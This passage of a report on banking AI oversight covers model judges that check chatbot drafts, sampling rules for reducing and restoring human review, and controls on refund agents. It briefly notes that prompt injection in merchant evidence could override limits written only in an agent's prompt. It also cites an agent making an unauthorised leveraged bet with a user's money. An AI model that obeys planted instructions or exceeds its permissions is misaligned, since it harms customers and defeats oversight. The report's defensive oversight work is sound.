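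Hang Seng Bank is testing a very similar "AI reviewer", which checks a chatbot's reply before the customer sees it, to make replies more accurate, better in tone and compliant (信報財經新聞, *恒生兩個用例入選金管局GenA.I.沙盒++*). In the first cohort, the information that Hang Seng's fraud-investigation tool extracted from synthetic cases matched the reference data more than 90% of the time. For the AI reviewer, the most useful results would be the share of bad replies it stops and the share of good ones it delays.

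### How well model judges agree with experts

Researchers usually test a judge by comparing its verdicts with those of experts. Raw agreement can be very misleading when errors are rare, as it was for the bank's two specialists, who gave the same verdict on 99% of drafts but agreed on only half of those that either marked as wrong. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement expected by chance:

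$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For the two specialists it is about 0.66.

The most encouraging figures in finance come from *Beyond Knowledge to Agency* (2025). It used four model judges, and three professionals with five to ten years' experience reviewed a tenth of the cases in 21 tasks. Agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.64 to 0.84. It was between 0.72 and 0.79 for extracting and interpreting facts from financial disclosures, the task most like checking a letter. However, the paper describes each value as an average over pairs of experts, so the figures may partly reflect agreement among the experts.

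Model judges agree less closely with people when the task is a matter of taste. In *Fund2Persona* (2026), 15 people, five of them from the finance industry, compared investment commentary and advice. A model judge chose the same best commentary as they did 52.7% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance. For pairs of advice, it agreed with them 78.7% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Corrected for chance as kappa is, these scores are about 0.41 and 0.57.

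*Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) sensibly checked the figures in AI-written investment reports against known data and used model judges only for qualities such as coherence and depth of analysis. Of the three model judges it compared with eight experts, GPT-5 came closest to the experts.

Results were worse in law. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) asked models whether selected passages adequately explained the outcome of cases at the European Court of Human Rights. The models' agreement with a legal expert was at best fair (kappa between 0.2 and 0.4), and even that was statistically unreliable because there were only 30 documents. The models also often disagreed about the same document, while the expert's judgments were stable.

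The best models of late 2026 are newer than all of these judges and probably do better. But the complaints bank can't infer from a kappa in investment research, however high, what share of unanswered grievances a judge would catch. For high-risk financial uses, *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* recommends calibrating the judge against human-rated examples, fixing its version and having experts recheck it periodically.

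### Correcting the judge's count

Suppose the bank has done this and knows that its judge flags 80% of drafts with a material error and passes 97% of good ones. In one week, the judge flags 80 of the 2,000 drafts, or 4%. Some of those flags are false alarms, and the judge has missed some errors, so the error rate isn't 4%.

Let p be the true error rate, S the share of errors the judge flags and G the share of good drafts it passes. The share of drafts it flags, q, is made up of real errors and false alarms:

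$$q = pS + (1-p)(1-G)$$

Solving for p gives

$$p = \frac{q + G - 1}{S + G - 1} = \frac{0.04 + 0.97 - 1}{0.80 + 0.97 - 1} = \frac{0.01}{0.77} \approx 1.3\%$$

This is the formula the bank used to correct for handlers' mistaken reports, written in terms of the good drafts the judge passes. About 26 drafts are wrong. The judge flags 21 of them and 59 good ones, so nearly three-quarters of its flags are false alarms.

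When errors are this rare, the estimate depends heavily on G. The error rate is 1.9% if the judge really passes 97.5% of good drafts, but under 0.7% if it passes 96.5%. The bank would need the judge's verdicts on about 4,500 drafts known to be good to estimate G to within half a percentage point.

It's easier to have specialists read the 80 flagged drafts. If they confirm 21 errors, the bank can divide 21 by the judge's catch rate of 0.80, which again gives about 26 wrong drafts. This calculation doesn't use G. The full formula is more useful when nobody has time to read what the judge flags, such as when the bank runs the judge over a year of old letters.

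### When models make the same mistake

A judge is little use if it tends to make the same errors as the model it checks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. This happened substantially more often when the models shared a developer or base architecture, and also when they were more accurate. Upgrading both the drafting model and the judge might therefore leave the bank with fewer errors but make the judge less likely to detect those that remain.

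Model judges may also favour their own outputs or those of related models, according to *LEXam* (2025), a benchmark of law exams. These are good reasons to buy the judge from a different developer, though that may not be enough. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Forecasting is an extreme case, since a surprising event makes nearly everyone wrong in the same direction.

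Adding more judges and taking a vote doesn't solve the problem either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right 84.3% of the time, less often than the best single model (90.5%). Yet at least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions. A bank could make better use of several judges by sending a draft to a person whenever they disagree, though this would produce many more false alarms.

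These tests mostly cover models' factual knowledge and predictions. When the task is to compare a fee with an account statement, the judge and the drafting model should make fewer of the same mistakes, provided the judge has the right statement. The bank can easily lose this benefit by giving both models the same outdated fee table, so the judge should get its figures directly from the account system.

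People and judges can share blind spots too. If handlers miss 30% of errors and the judge misses 20%, and their misses are independent, together they miss

$$0.30 \times 0.20 = 6\%$$

If handlers also miss every error the judge misses, together they miss 20%. The bank can measure the overlap by running the judge on its 200 seeded errors, of which handlers missed 60. If the judge misses 12 of those 60, the misses look independent. If it misses 40, the overlap is complete, and handlers catch nothing that the judge doesn't. A result near 40 is quite possible, because an unanswered grievance in a long, rambling complaint is hard for anybody to spot.

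The order of the checks matters as much as the overlap. The next table assumes 30 wrong drafts a week and four minutes per human check. For the case where handlers and the judge both check every draft, it also assumes that somebody acts on every correct flag.

| Arrangement | Staff hours a week | Wrong letters sent |
|---|---|---|
| Handlers read everything, no judge | 133 | 9 |
| Handlers and judge both check everything, independent misses | About 138 | About 2 |
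| Handlers and judge both check everything, complete overlap | About 138 | 6 |
| Handlers read only flagged drafts and find every error in them | About 5.5 | 6 |
| Handlers read only flagged drafts and find 70% of the errors in them | About 5.5 | 13 |

Replacing full review with the judge increases the number of wrong letters from nine to 13 (last row), even though the judge catches more errors than the handlers do. An error now reaches the customer if either the judge misses it or a handler dismisses the flag as another false alarm. Handlers should do better when the judge gives a reason for its flag, but with three false alarms for every real error, they may also learn to ignore its flags.

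### What the bank must show before a judge replaces a person

An automated judge can't replace a person where the law requires one. For other letters, the bank should compare the wrong letters sent under the new arrangement with those sent under full review, and count what handlers do with the judge's flags. It can do this without risk by running the judge for several weeks while handlers still read everything. Handlers shouldn't see the judge's verdicts on drafts they are reviewing, because they may read less carefully when it has passed one. A separate group can review the flagged drafts as if nobody else were going to read them.

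The judge has to catch enough errors of each type, and serious errors in particular. A judge that finds every wrong date but only half of the false promises could replace the handler's check of dates, while a person still checks for false promises. The test set should include real errors that handlers missed as well as seeded ones. The bank must repeat the test when it changes the judge or the drafting model, because a new drafting model may make errors that the judge wasn't tested on.

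Once the judge is in use, seeded errors are the quickest way to notice that it has got worse. The bank can run 200 of them every night through a separate copy of the system, where none can reach a customer. If the judge usually flags 160 and one morning the count is 110, the bank can have people start checking the letters again that day. The bank has to keep adding new examples, or it will end up tuning the judge to a fixed set of errors.

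Seeded errors can't reveal a kind of mistake that nobody has thought of, so specialists should also read a random sample of the letters the judge has passed, without seeing its scores. Reading 100 letters a week at 15 minutes each takes 25 hours. Reading the flags brings the weekly total to about 30 hours, compared with 133 for full review. If six wrong letters a week are getting through, the sample will contain one only about every three weeks. Even so, the bank shouldn't give this job to a third model to save the 25 hours, because a mistake common to all three models might go unnoticed until a customer complained.

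## Reducing review in steps and restoring it

The complaints bank's handlers still read all 2,000 draft letters each week, and the bank now has to decide which drafts it can send unread. It has already excluded any letters that the law requires a person to handle. A step-down is a planned move to less human review, made once the bank has the evidence it specified beforehand. The written decision should be specific enough to test, so it should state the types of letter it covers, the share that handlers will still read and the date it expires.

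### The evidence to collect first

After ten weeks of full review, the bank might hold this evidence:

| Evidence | What the bank has | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | Handlers caught 140 of 200 seeded errors (70%) | Full review still lets about nine wrong letters out each week |
| Limit on serious errors | None reported in 20,000 drafts | The true rate is probably below 1 in 4,700 |
| Comparison with staff working without AI | 8 wrong letters in 400, against 6 in 400 of the model's drafts | The model shows no sign of being worse |
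| Results by customer group | 1% wrong for current accounts and cards, 4% for mortgages, 6% for letters in Polish | Mortgage and Polish letters stay under full review |
| Tested restoration triggers | In a drill, handlers resumed full review within three hours | The bank can reverse the decision the same day |
| A named person who signs | The head of complaints, with the risk department's written agreement | Someone has to explain the decision if it goes wrong |

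Today's error rate under full review, 0.45% of released letters, is a fairer baseline for judging the model than the 2% that handlers got wrong working alone before the bank had a model. The bank has shown that it can achieve today's rate and knows what it costs. Sending every draft unread would raise the rate to 1.5%, which is lower than the handlers' rate but more than triple today's.

MASAI, a Swedish medical trial described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, shows how to make such a comparison properly. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms read either with AI support or by standard double reading. AI support cut reading work by 44%, and detection rose from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women. The researchers also counted interval cancers, which surface between screenings and can reveal what readers missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and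 1.76 without, so AI support met the trial's standard for being no worse.

The bank could similarly choose half its letters at random for full review, review only a sample of the other half, and count the errors customers later report in each. Suppose errors remain in 0.45% of letters under full review and 0.9% under sampling, and customers report a third of those errors. The bank would need about 15,600 letters in each half, or 16 weeks, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It should limit the trial to letters where an error would be easy to correct.

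The person who signs off on a cut in review should be accountable for the letters as well as the budget. Commonwealth Bank's *Our Approach to Adopting AI* (2025) commits the Australian bank to identifying the employees accountable for each AI system and documenting what they are accountable for. The bank also requires an authorised person to approve a model before deployment. The complaints bank should require the same approval for a cut in review, since the cut can change what customers receive as much as a new model would.

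### When a review pays for itself

Reviewing an output pays when

$$\text{cost of review} < \text{error rate} \times \text{catch rate} \times \text{loss per error}$$

At £30 an hour, a four-minute check costs £2. If 1.5% of letters contain an error and reviewers catch 70% of those errors, checking prevents about one error in every 95 letters. The average check saves £1.58 if each error costs £150 and £5.25 if each costs £500, so it is worth making only in the second case. The break-even loss is about £190 per error.

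The break-even point differs by type of letter. This table assumes that handlers catch 70% of errors in each:

| Letters | Error rate | Review pays if an error costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| Current accounts and cards, in English | 1% | £286 |
| Mortgages, in English | 4% | £71 |
| All products, in Polish | 6% | £48 |

The loss should include compensation, the time it takes to reopen the complaint, and any harm to the customer that the compensation doesn't cover. If the bank leaves out that harm, it will review too little whenever customers bear most of the harm themselves.

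If a model judge checked the drafts first, the bank would get far more from its handlers by giving them time to read the flagged drafts properly than by having them hurry through everything. Suppose the judge flags 24 of the 30 wrong drafts and 59 good ones. At a loss of £500 per wrong draft, a handler saves about £100 on average by reading a flagged draft and about £1.10 by reading one the judge has passed. The second figure would be even lower if handlers tended to miss the same errors as the judge.

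The American statistician W. Edwards Deming used a similar comparison to argue against sampling. According to Baudin (2017), Deming called sampling incoming goods a waste of money in 1986 and proposed a threshold for choosing between inspecting nothing and inspecting everything. If the error rate is known and constant, checking any letter of the same type is worth the same amount. Checking therefore saves money on all of them or on none, so a 10% sample is never the cheapest choice.

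But the bank doesn't know that its error rate will stay constant. Deming's criterion assumes that someone is continuously monitoring the process, and the bank monitors unread letters by sampling them. The sample is valuable mainly because it can show that the error rate is rising, a benefit the cost test leaves out. Baudin also describes how factories commonly inspect everything from a new supplier until quality improves, and accept goods from a trusted supplier without inspection. This closely resembles the idea of reviewing generative AI in its early stage.

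### Why averages fail for very large losses

Suppose one letter in 100,000 contains an error that costs the bank £1 million. This adds £10 to the expected loss on every letter, enough to justify full review even if handlers catch only a quarter of these errors. But the bank drafts only 20,000 letters in ten weeks, so there is an 82% chance that no such error occurs and the average loss from these errors in the bank's records is zero. If one does occur, the recorded average is £50 a letter, five times too high.

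The bank can be more cautious by putting the upper limit on the serious error rate into the cost test, instead of its best estimate. After n drafts in which handlers report no serious errors, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/(cn), where c is the catch rate. Multiplying by the catch rate and the loss L gives the most that a review is likely to save:

$$\frac{3}{cn} \times c \times L = \frac{3L}{n}$$

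If a serious error costs £50,000, the bank needs 75,000 drafts without one, or about 38 weeks' worth, for the saving from a review to fall below its £2 cost. If the error costs £1 million, the bank needs 1.5 million drafts, which would take over 14 years. These thresholds don't depend on the catch rate, which cancels out of the calculation.

Some losses are too large to treat as an average cost, even when the bank knows their probability. A lender with £20 million of capital can't count a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing all of it as a cost of £20,000, because it wouldn't survive the loss to benefit from the years without one. The bank should therefore identify the letters and memos that could cause such a loss, keep a person reading all of them, and apply the cost test only to the rest.

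### Dodge's sampling rule

For the remaining letters, a rule from factory inspection tells the bank when to start sampling and when to stop. Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, traces it to Harold Dodge, a pioneer of statistical quality control, who published it in 1943 for goods coming off a production line. It has two steps:

1. Check every item until i in a row are clean.
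2. Then check only a fraction f, chosen without bias. At the first error, go back to step 1.

Let p be the error rate and q = 1 − p. During full review, each attempt at a clean run ends with an error or with the i-th clean letter, and lasts (1 − qⁱ)/p letters on average. The chance that an attempt succeeds is qⁱ, so the bank needs 1/qⁱ attempts on average. The expected length of a period of full review is therefore

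$$u = \frac{1-q^i}{p\,q^i}$$

During sampling, the chance that any given letter is both checked and wrong is fp, so a period of sampling lasts on average

$$v = \frac{1}{fp}$$

letters. Handlers read all of the u letters and a fraction f of the v letters. The share they read in the long run, F, and the released error rate are

$$F = \frac{u+fv}{u+v}, \qquad \text{released error rate} = p(1-F)$$

With i = 300 and f = 1/20, the rule gives these results:

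| Error rate | Average period of full review | Average period of sampling | Share reviewed | Released error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 412 letters | 10,000 letters | 9% | 0.18% |
| 0.5% | 700 letters | 4,000 letters | 19% | 0.40% |
| 1% | 1,939 letters | 2,000 letters | 52% | 0.48% |
| 1.5% | 6,142 letters | 1,333 letters | 83% | 0.25% |

If the model's error rate were 0.2%, the bank would alternate between about a day of full review and five weeks of sampling. At 1.5%, it would alternate between about three weeks of full review and three or four days of sampling. The bank doesn't need to know the error rate in advance, because a worse model rarely produces 300 error-free letters in a row.

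The released error rate peaks at about 0.51%, when 0.84% of drafts are wrong. Above 0.84%, the extra review stops more errors than the model adds. The bank's choice of i and f therefore sets the highest average error rate it will accept in the letters it sends. If it halved i to 150, that maximum would rise to about 1%, and handlers would read 19% of drafts instead of 52% when 1% of drafts are wrong.

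The bank can choose f by deciding how quickly it wants to notice a fault. If a fault spoils 5% of letters, and handlers check one letter in 20 and catch 70% of the errors in those they check, the chance that they catch none in a week's 2,000 letters is (1 − 0.05 × 0.7 × 0.05)²⁰⁰⁰, or 3%. For the 50 Polish letters a week, it is over 90%. The bank therefore needs to check a much larger share of the letters in a small group, or all of them.

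### What the rule assumes

Dodge assumed that inspectors find every error in the items they check. The complaints bank's handlers catch only 70%, so when 1.5% of drafts are wrong, they report errors in 1.05% and reach 300 apparently clean letters sooner. They therefore read 56% of letters, rather than the 83% they would read if they caught every error. They also miss errors in the letters they read, so the released error rate is p(1 − cF), where p is the share of drafts that are wrong, c is the share of errors the handlers catch in the letters they read, and F is the share of letters they read. This gives a rate of 0.92%, or 18 wrong letters a week, compared with the five that Dodge's formula predicts and the nine sent under full review.

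Reviewers who miss more errors therefore leave full review sooner, and handlers who found none would leave after 300 letters. Dividing i by the catch rate raises it from 300 to about 430 and brings the share of letters reviewed back to 83%. The released error rate is still 0.63%, because a sampling rule can't make handlers better at finding errors than they are under full review.

Handlers may also have a reason not to report mistakes. Someone who finds one in letter 290 knows that reporting it means at least 430 more letters of review for everyone. Seeded errors and the specialists' random sample would both expose unreported mistakes, but the seeded errors must not reset the count.

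The formulas also assume statistical control, which Derman, Johns and Lieberman define in *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control* as a constant probability of error and independence between items. *The Effect on AOQ in CSP-1 by a Type of Production Process* (1992) calls the independence assumption unrealistic even for goods on a conveyor belt. It is also unrealistic for complaint letters, because one outdated fee table can cause errors in dozens of consecutive letters.

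Without statistical control, the rule still limits the errors released, as Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved, but the limit is different. Hryniewicz gives it as

$$\frac{1/f-1}{1/f+i} = \frac{19}{320} \approx 5.9\%$$

This is almost 12 times the 0.51% maximum. To reach the higher figure, the model would have to make no mistakes during full review and get every letter wrong during sampling. Each cycle would then have 300 correct letters followed by an average of 20 wrong ones, and handlers would catch only the last. Hryniewicz cites a description of this case as the work of an all-knowing "evil demon" trying to outsmart the inspector.

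A more plausible case is a fee table that goes out of date while the bank is sampling. If handlers check one letter in 20 and never miss an error, an average of 19 wrong letters go out before they find one. If they catch only 70% of the errors in the letters they check, the average is about 28. These averages don't depend on how common the fault is, but the wrong letters go out sooner if it affects half of all letters than if it affects 5%.

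The formulas also give long-run averages. In Mayureesawan's simulations, with error rates from 0.5% to 5%, they were very good approximations once a production line had made at least 2,000 items. The complaints bank drafts that many letters in a week, but at 40 credit memos a week, it would take almost a year to produce 2,000 of them.

### Adapting the rule to letters

Hryniewicz considers the return to full review after a single error the plan's weakest point, because the workload then changes often. At an error rate of 1%, the bank would switch about once a week, which would make staffing very difficult. Dodge and a colleague, Torrey, addressed this in 1951 with a version that returns to full review only if a second error turns up soon after the first, usually within the next i sampled items. That version reacts slowly to a sudden fault, so they then added an immediate check of the next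 four items after any error.

Another version, published by Lieberman and Solomon in 1955, reduces inspection in several steps. After i clean items, the inspector checks a fraction f, after another i clean items f², and so on. An error sends the inspector back one level. Applied with f = 1/4 to the 1,700 letters about current accounts and cards, while handlers keep reading all 300 mortgage and Polish letters, it would look like this:

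| Level | Current account and card letters read | All letters read | Hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full review | 1,700 | 2,000 | 133 |
| First step | 425 | 725 | 48 |
| Second step | 106 | 406 | 27 |

The first step saves 85 hours a week and the second only another 21. The bank might reasonably stop at the first for several months, since the extra sampling takes little time and finds a fault about four times as fast. The bank could go back one level after a material error and return to full review after a serious one. In a stricter version from 1957, the inspector returns to full inspection after any error.

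Because letters are easy to hold for a short time, the bank can also protect customers while it samples. In one of Derman and colleagues' modified sampling plans, inspectors who find a faulty item check the rest of its group. The bank could hold letters in groups of 20, have a handler read one at random and release the other 19 only if that letter has no errors. Each group would take less than half an hour to fill. If errors were independent, this would barely reduce the error rate among released letters, because an error in one letter would not make the other 19 more likely to be wrong. It helps when errors cluster, as they do after a failed payment run.

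### Triggers for restoring review

A restoration trigger is an event or measurement, fixed in advance, that brings fuller review back. Settling it beforehand matters because, once the bank has moved the reviewers to other work, the manager who would have to recall them has a reason to wait for one more week of data. The complaints bank might use these:

| Trigger | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|
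| Serious error in a letter already sent | One | Full review of that type of letter the same day |
| Specialists' weekly random sample | Five wrong letters in 100 | Full review until someone finds the cause |
| Change to the model, prompt or source documents | Any material change | Full review while the bank starts a new count |
| New kind of complaint | First case | Full review of that kind |
| Handlers' catch rate | Fewer than 45 of 80 seeded errors in four weeks | No further step-downs; repair the review itself |
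| Age of the evidence | 12 months since the signature | Full review unless someone signs again |

A trigger that is too sensitive will cause false alarms. If 1.5% of unread letters are wrong, a weekly random sample of 100 will contain five or more wrong ones about once a year by chance. With a threshold of three, the bank would have about ten false alarms a year, and managers would start explaining them away. A threshold of five delays real alarms, however. If the error rate rises to 5%, the bank has a 56% chance of noticing in the first week and an 81% chance within two.

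A low catch rate needs a different response from the others. If handlers are finding only half of the errors, having them read more letters won't help much until the bank finds the cause, such as a broken link to account statements. In the meantime, the bank can send the riskiest letters to specialists.

Triggers like these work only if the complaints supervisor can stop the letters, and many banks don't seem ready to act on them. *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* (Crosman, 2026) covers a study by the software and information company Wolters Kluwer, which found that most banks were unprepared to stop a malfunctioning AI model or report its failure.

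The bank can test whether it is able to restore review by declaring a false alarm twice a year without warning the department. Checking a day's 400 letters takes about 27 hours of work, or 80 minutes from each of 20 handlers. The drill should measure how long it takes until no letter goes out unread, and whether handlers who return to reviewing can still find errors planted in the letters. It should also test whether the bank can list the letters a fault has affected, because restoring review doesn't help customers who have already received them.

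### Keeping reviewers in practice

Colonoscopy provides the most direct evidence on whether people lose a skill when AI helps them with it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a before-and-after study of doctors who began using AI routinely to find growths called adenomas. The share of colonoscopies without AI in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% before routine use to 22.4% afterwards. The review treats this as a signal rather than proof, because something else, such as the mix of patients, may have changed between the two periods.

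Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss. They followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. This table gives the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

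| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change between the first and last phases in either group. But the trial was too small to rule out a decline. For the experienced doctors, the 95% interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the earlier study. Among the seven inexperienced doctors, three performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

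The complaint handlers will probably lose more practice than these doctors did. The doctors still performed every colonoscopy themselves, whereas 20 handlers checking a 5% sample read only 100 letters a week between them, or five each, which takes 20 minutes. If 1.5% of drafts are wrong, each handler will come across an error about once every 13 weeks and will miss nearly a third of those. If a bank suddenly restored full review after a year of this, it would be relying on handlers who had each found perhaps three errors in that time.

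Seeding errors is the remedy that takes the least work. Two a week for each handler would give everyone regular practice and keep the catch rate up to date. The bank could also have handlers write 40 letters a week without the model, which would take about 13 hours at 20 minutes each. This would keep handlers in practice at writing from scratch, which they need to do when they reject a draft or the model is unavailable. It would also let the bank keep comparing the model with staff working alone.

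At this bank, handlers still investigate each complaint and decide the outcome, so they should stay familiar with the fee rules and the customers' files. If the bank later had a model investigate complaints as well, handlers could lose the knowledge they need to recognise a wrong decision, and a few seeded errors a week would be a poor substitute for doing the investigations themselves.

### Firms that brought people back

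Two financial firms that had replaced human customer service work with AI publicly changed course in 2025. Their cases show how a firm can misjudge the number of people it needs. They don't show how cutting review affects a bank's error rate, because neither firm was known to have stopped checking AI-written text before release.

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, had relied heavily on AI chatbots for customer service. In February 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that AI could already do all the jobs people do. In May he said the company had put too much weight on cost when organising its customer service, and that "what you end up having is lower quality" (Fortune, 2025). PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* describes a trial in which remote agents could log in to work, much as Uber drivers do. Siemiatkowski hoped these workers would eventually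 replace the few thousand agents Klarna used through outside firms, and promised that customers would always be able to reach a person.

Klarna reversed course only partly. Apart from these freelance agents, it kept its policy of not replacing employees who left. By Siemiatkowski's account, its mistake was judging the change mainly by cost. The complaints bank would make the same mistake if it counted the hours saved by reducing review but stopped measuring the quality of the letters it released.

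Commonwealth Bank announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot. The bank used the bot to sort incoming calls, according to *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot* (Crozier, 2025). *‘Not redundant’* (The Market Online, 2025) reports that the bank had expected the bot to reduce calls by 2,000 a week, but calls increased. The Finance Sector Union said managers were offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phones.

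In August the bank reversed the decision. It told Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations", and apologised to the employees. They could keep their jobs, move elsewhere in the bank or take redundancy. Calls might have risen for reasons unrelated to the bot, but the bank had based the cuts on an expected fall in calls, which didn't happen.

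Commonwealth Bank could reverse its decision within weeks because it could still offer the same people their jobs back, while Klarna had to recruit. The complaints bank should keep its reviewers in the department, on other work, until a reduction in review has lasted through at least one busy period and one model update. This will delay part of the saving, and the business case should allow for that.

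No bank, insurer or investment firm seems to have published the test it uses to decide when people can check fewer AI outputs. Commonwealth Bank's 2025 report on its use of AI describes human oversight as necessary, describes tools developers can use to compare error rates between customer groups, and says that safety measures may include ways to shut a model down or fall back on another process. These general requirements don't specify what error rate or catch rate would justify less review. Firms may prefer to keep such numbers private, since a customer who received a wrong letter could cite a published error tolerance of, say, 0.5% against the firm.

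## Reviewing AI agents that take actions

The complaints model only drafts letters, so a bad draft does no harm until somebody sends it. Suppose the same bank wants an AI agent to handle disputed card payments, where a customer says she never made a payment or never received what she paid for. The agent reads the claim, finds the payment, asks the merchant for evidence, refunds the customer and claims the money back from the merchant's bank. It handles 500 disputes a day, and each takes about 20 steps.

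In The Asian Banker's *How much authority should banks give AI agents?*, Lee Wan Sie, who works on AI governance at Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, explains that generative AI has mostly raised questions about what a system produces, while agents also raise questions about what a system is authorized to do. The bank has to decide how much money the dispute agent can move, and to whom, before anyone asks whether a particular refund is right.

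### Why approving every step fails

If a person approves every step, 500 disputes a day with 20 steps each require 10,000 approvals. Settling those disputes by hand, at half an hour each, would take staff 250 hours. The approvals take just as long at 90 seconds each, so the agent saves staff time only if people approve faster than that. At 30 seconds each, the approvals take 83 hours, or 12 people working seven hours, but 30 seconds isn't enough to read much of a case. Approvals also slow the agent down, and if each one waits ten minutes in a queue, a dispute takes more than three hours.

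Small error rates add up over many steps. If 1% of steps go wrong, independently of each other, the share of disputes with at least one wrong step is

$$1 - 0.99^{20} \approx 18\%$$

or about 91 disputes a day. To bring this down to 1.5%, the error rate of the complaint letters, the agent could get only about one step in 1,300 wrong. This calculation is rather pessimistic, because an agent may notice a mistake and correct it, and opening the wrong document first often does no harm.

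Some mistakes carry into later steps, where they are much harder to see. Suppose a customer complains that a £600 sofa never arrived, and the agent records this as a payment she didn't authorise. It then blocks her card, refunds the £600 and files a fraud claim against the furniture shop. Each of these would be the right response to a stolen card. A reviewer who is shown only the fraud claim sees a properly completed form, and automation bias makes them less likely to check further. To find the mistake, they would have to read the customer's first message. One careful review of the whole case is therefore more useful than 20 brief checks of individual steps.

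Using several agents makes this worse. If the dispute agent passed its cases to a separate payments agent, the second agent might accept "unauthorised payment" as an established fact. *From Tasks to Teams* (2025) argues that financial benchmarks reward accuracy and investment returns but don't measure the risks that arise when agents cooperate, share tools and handle real money. It proposes an auditing agent that runs ten probes on a team of agents, covering the models, workflow, interactions and wider system.

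### What the bank can use instead

The bank can combine several controls, which leave a person with different amounts of information and power:

| Control | What a person can still see | What a person can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on amount and recipient | Running totals and blocked attempts | The limits, but not an action that falls within them |
| Approval of irreversible or unusual actions | The whole case, before the action | The action itself |
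| Delayed execution | A batch of pending actions | Any of them, until the deadline |
| Stop control | Live counts and alerts | Whether the agent continues, but not what it has already done |
| Records | Every step, afterwards | The remedy and the future set-up |

The payment system, not the model, should enforce limits. If the £100 limit is only a sentence in the agent's prompt, instructions planted in a merchant's evidence (prompt injection) could override it. The payment system can reject any automatic refund above £100, or to any account except the one that made the payment, whatever the agent writes.

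A £100 limit on each refund isn't enough, because 500 refunds of £100 would total £50,000 a day. If small refunds normally total about £13,000 a day, a daily cap of £20,000 leaves room for busy days and limits how much the bank can lose. Fraudsters who discover the £100 limit will claim £95, so the bank also needs a limit per customer, perhaps two automatic refunds every three months. Even with all these limits, the agent can still approve a £60 refund by mistake.

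Human approval makes most sense for actions that the bank can't reverse or that look unusual. Whether an action can be reversed depends on what has since happened to the customer as well as on the bank's software. The bank can take back a temporary refund with one entry in its books, but if the customer has already spent the money on rent, she may be unable to pay her next bill. A fixed rule should define "unusual", for example as a sum far above the customer's normal spending or a first dispute with a merchant. Ordinary software should apply the rule rather than the agent, because an agent that has misread a case may not flag it as unusual.

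Delayed execution means holding the agent's actions for a while before they take effect. If the bank holds refunds until 4 p.m., a supervisor can notice that 40 refunds in the day's batch concern one merchant, a pattern that nobody approving single refunds would see. The merchant may have gone bankrupt, or the agent may have misread a change in its trading name. The delay has to be short, since UK banks must generally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The bank must also decide what happens if nobody looks at the batch. If the refunds go out anyway, they will go unreviewed on busy afternoons, so the larger ones should wait for a person.

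Researchers from Microsoft Research, Google DeepMind, Columbia University and two smaller organisations have made a related proposal, the Agentic Risk Standard, which would protect users' money in ways similar to escrow (a third party holds the money until the work is done) and insurance. Fortune (2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to convert $10,000 into Canadian dollars. The agent misreads the instructions, makes an unauthorised bet with borrowed money and loses everything. At present, nobody has to repay the user. Such protection matters more for agents that trade with customers' money than for the dispute agent, whose mistaken refunds cost the bank.

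A stop control puts a human on the loop only if the agent works slowly enough to be stopped in time. Suppose a supervisor takes 20 minutes to notice a fault and stop the agent. An agent that handles 50 disputes an hour will process about 17 in that time, and one that clears a backlog of 500 in ten minutes will process them all. The bank therefore also needs to limit the agent's speed, such as to 60 refunds an hour.

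Stopping the agent also leaves cases half finished. Some customers will have a blocked card and no replacement on the way, and the bank may miss a deadline for claiming money from a merchant. *Frontier and agentic AI* (2026), a research paper from Dubai's financial regulator, the DFSA, has a chapter on recovery that includes finishing incomplete work and reconciling the outcomes. The dispute team needs a list of open cases and enough people who know how to finish them by hand.

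The records should let somebody reconstruct what the agent read, what it proposed, which limits the software applied, who approved the action and what the payment system did. The software should record each proposal before the action begins. Otherwise, a crash could leave no record of a refund that has already gone out.

### Singapore's runtime framework

On 3 July 2026, MAS, with financial institutions and technology firms, published a white paper that combines several of these controls in one framework, Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR). "Runtime" means while the agent is working. According to Xinhua's *Singapore unveils safeguards framework for AI agents in finance* (2026), MAS wants the framework to address agents that act faster than people can practically oversee.

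Under SAFR, a firm sets an agent's mandate, policies and risk limits in advance. When the agent proposes an action, a checkpoint compares the proposal with all three and records it before the agent takes any action. Fintech News Singapore reports that the framework also covers how a firm triggers human review. SAFR applies to agents that act on their own, for example by starting payments, submitting trading orders or approving credit. Charltons Quantum says it builds on the MindForge toolkit.

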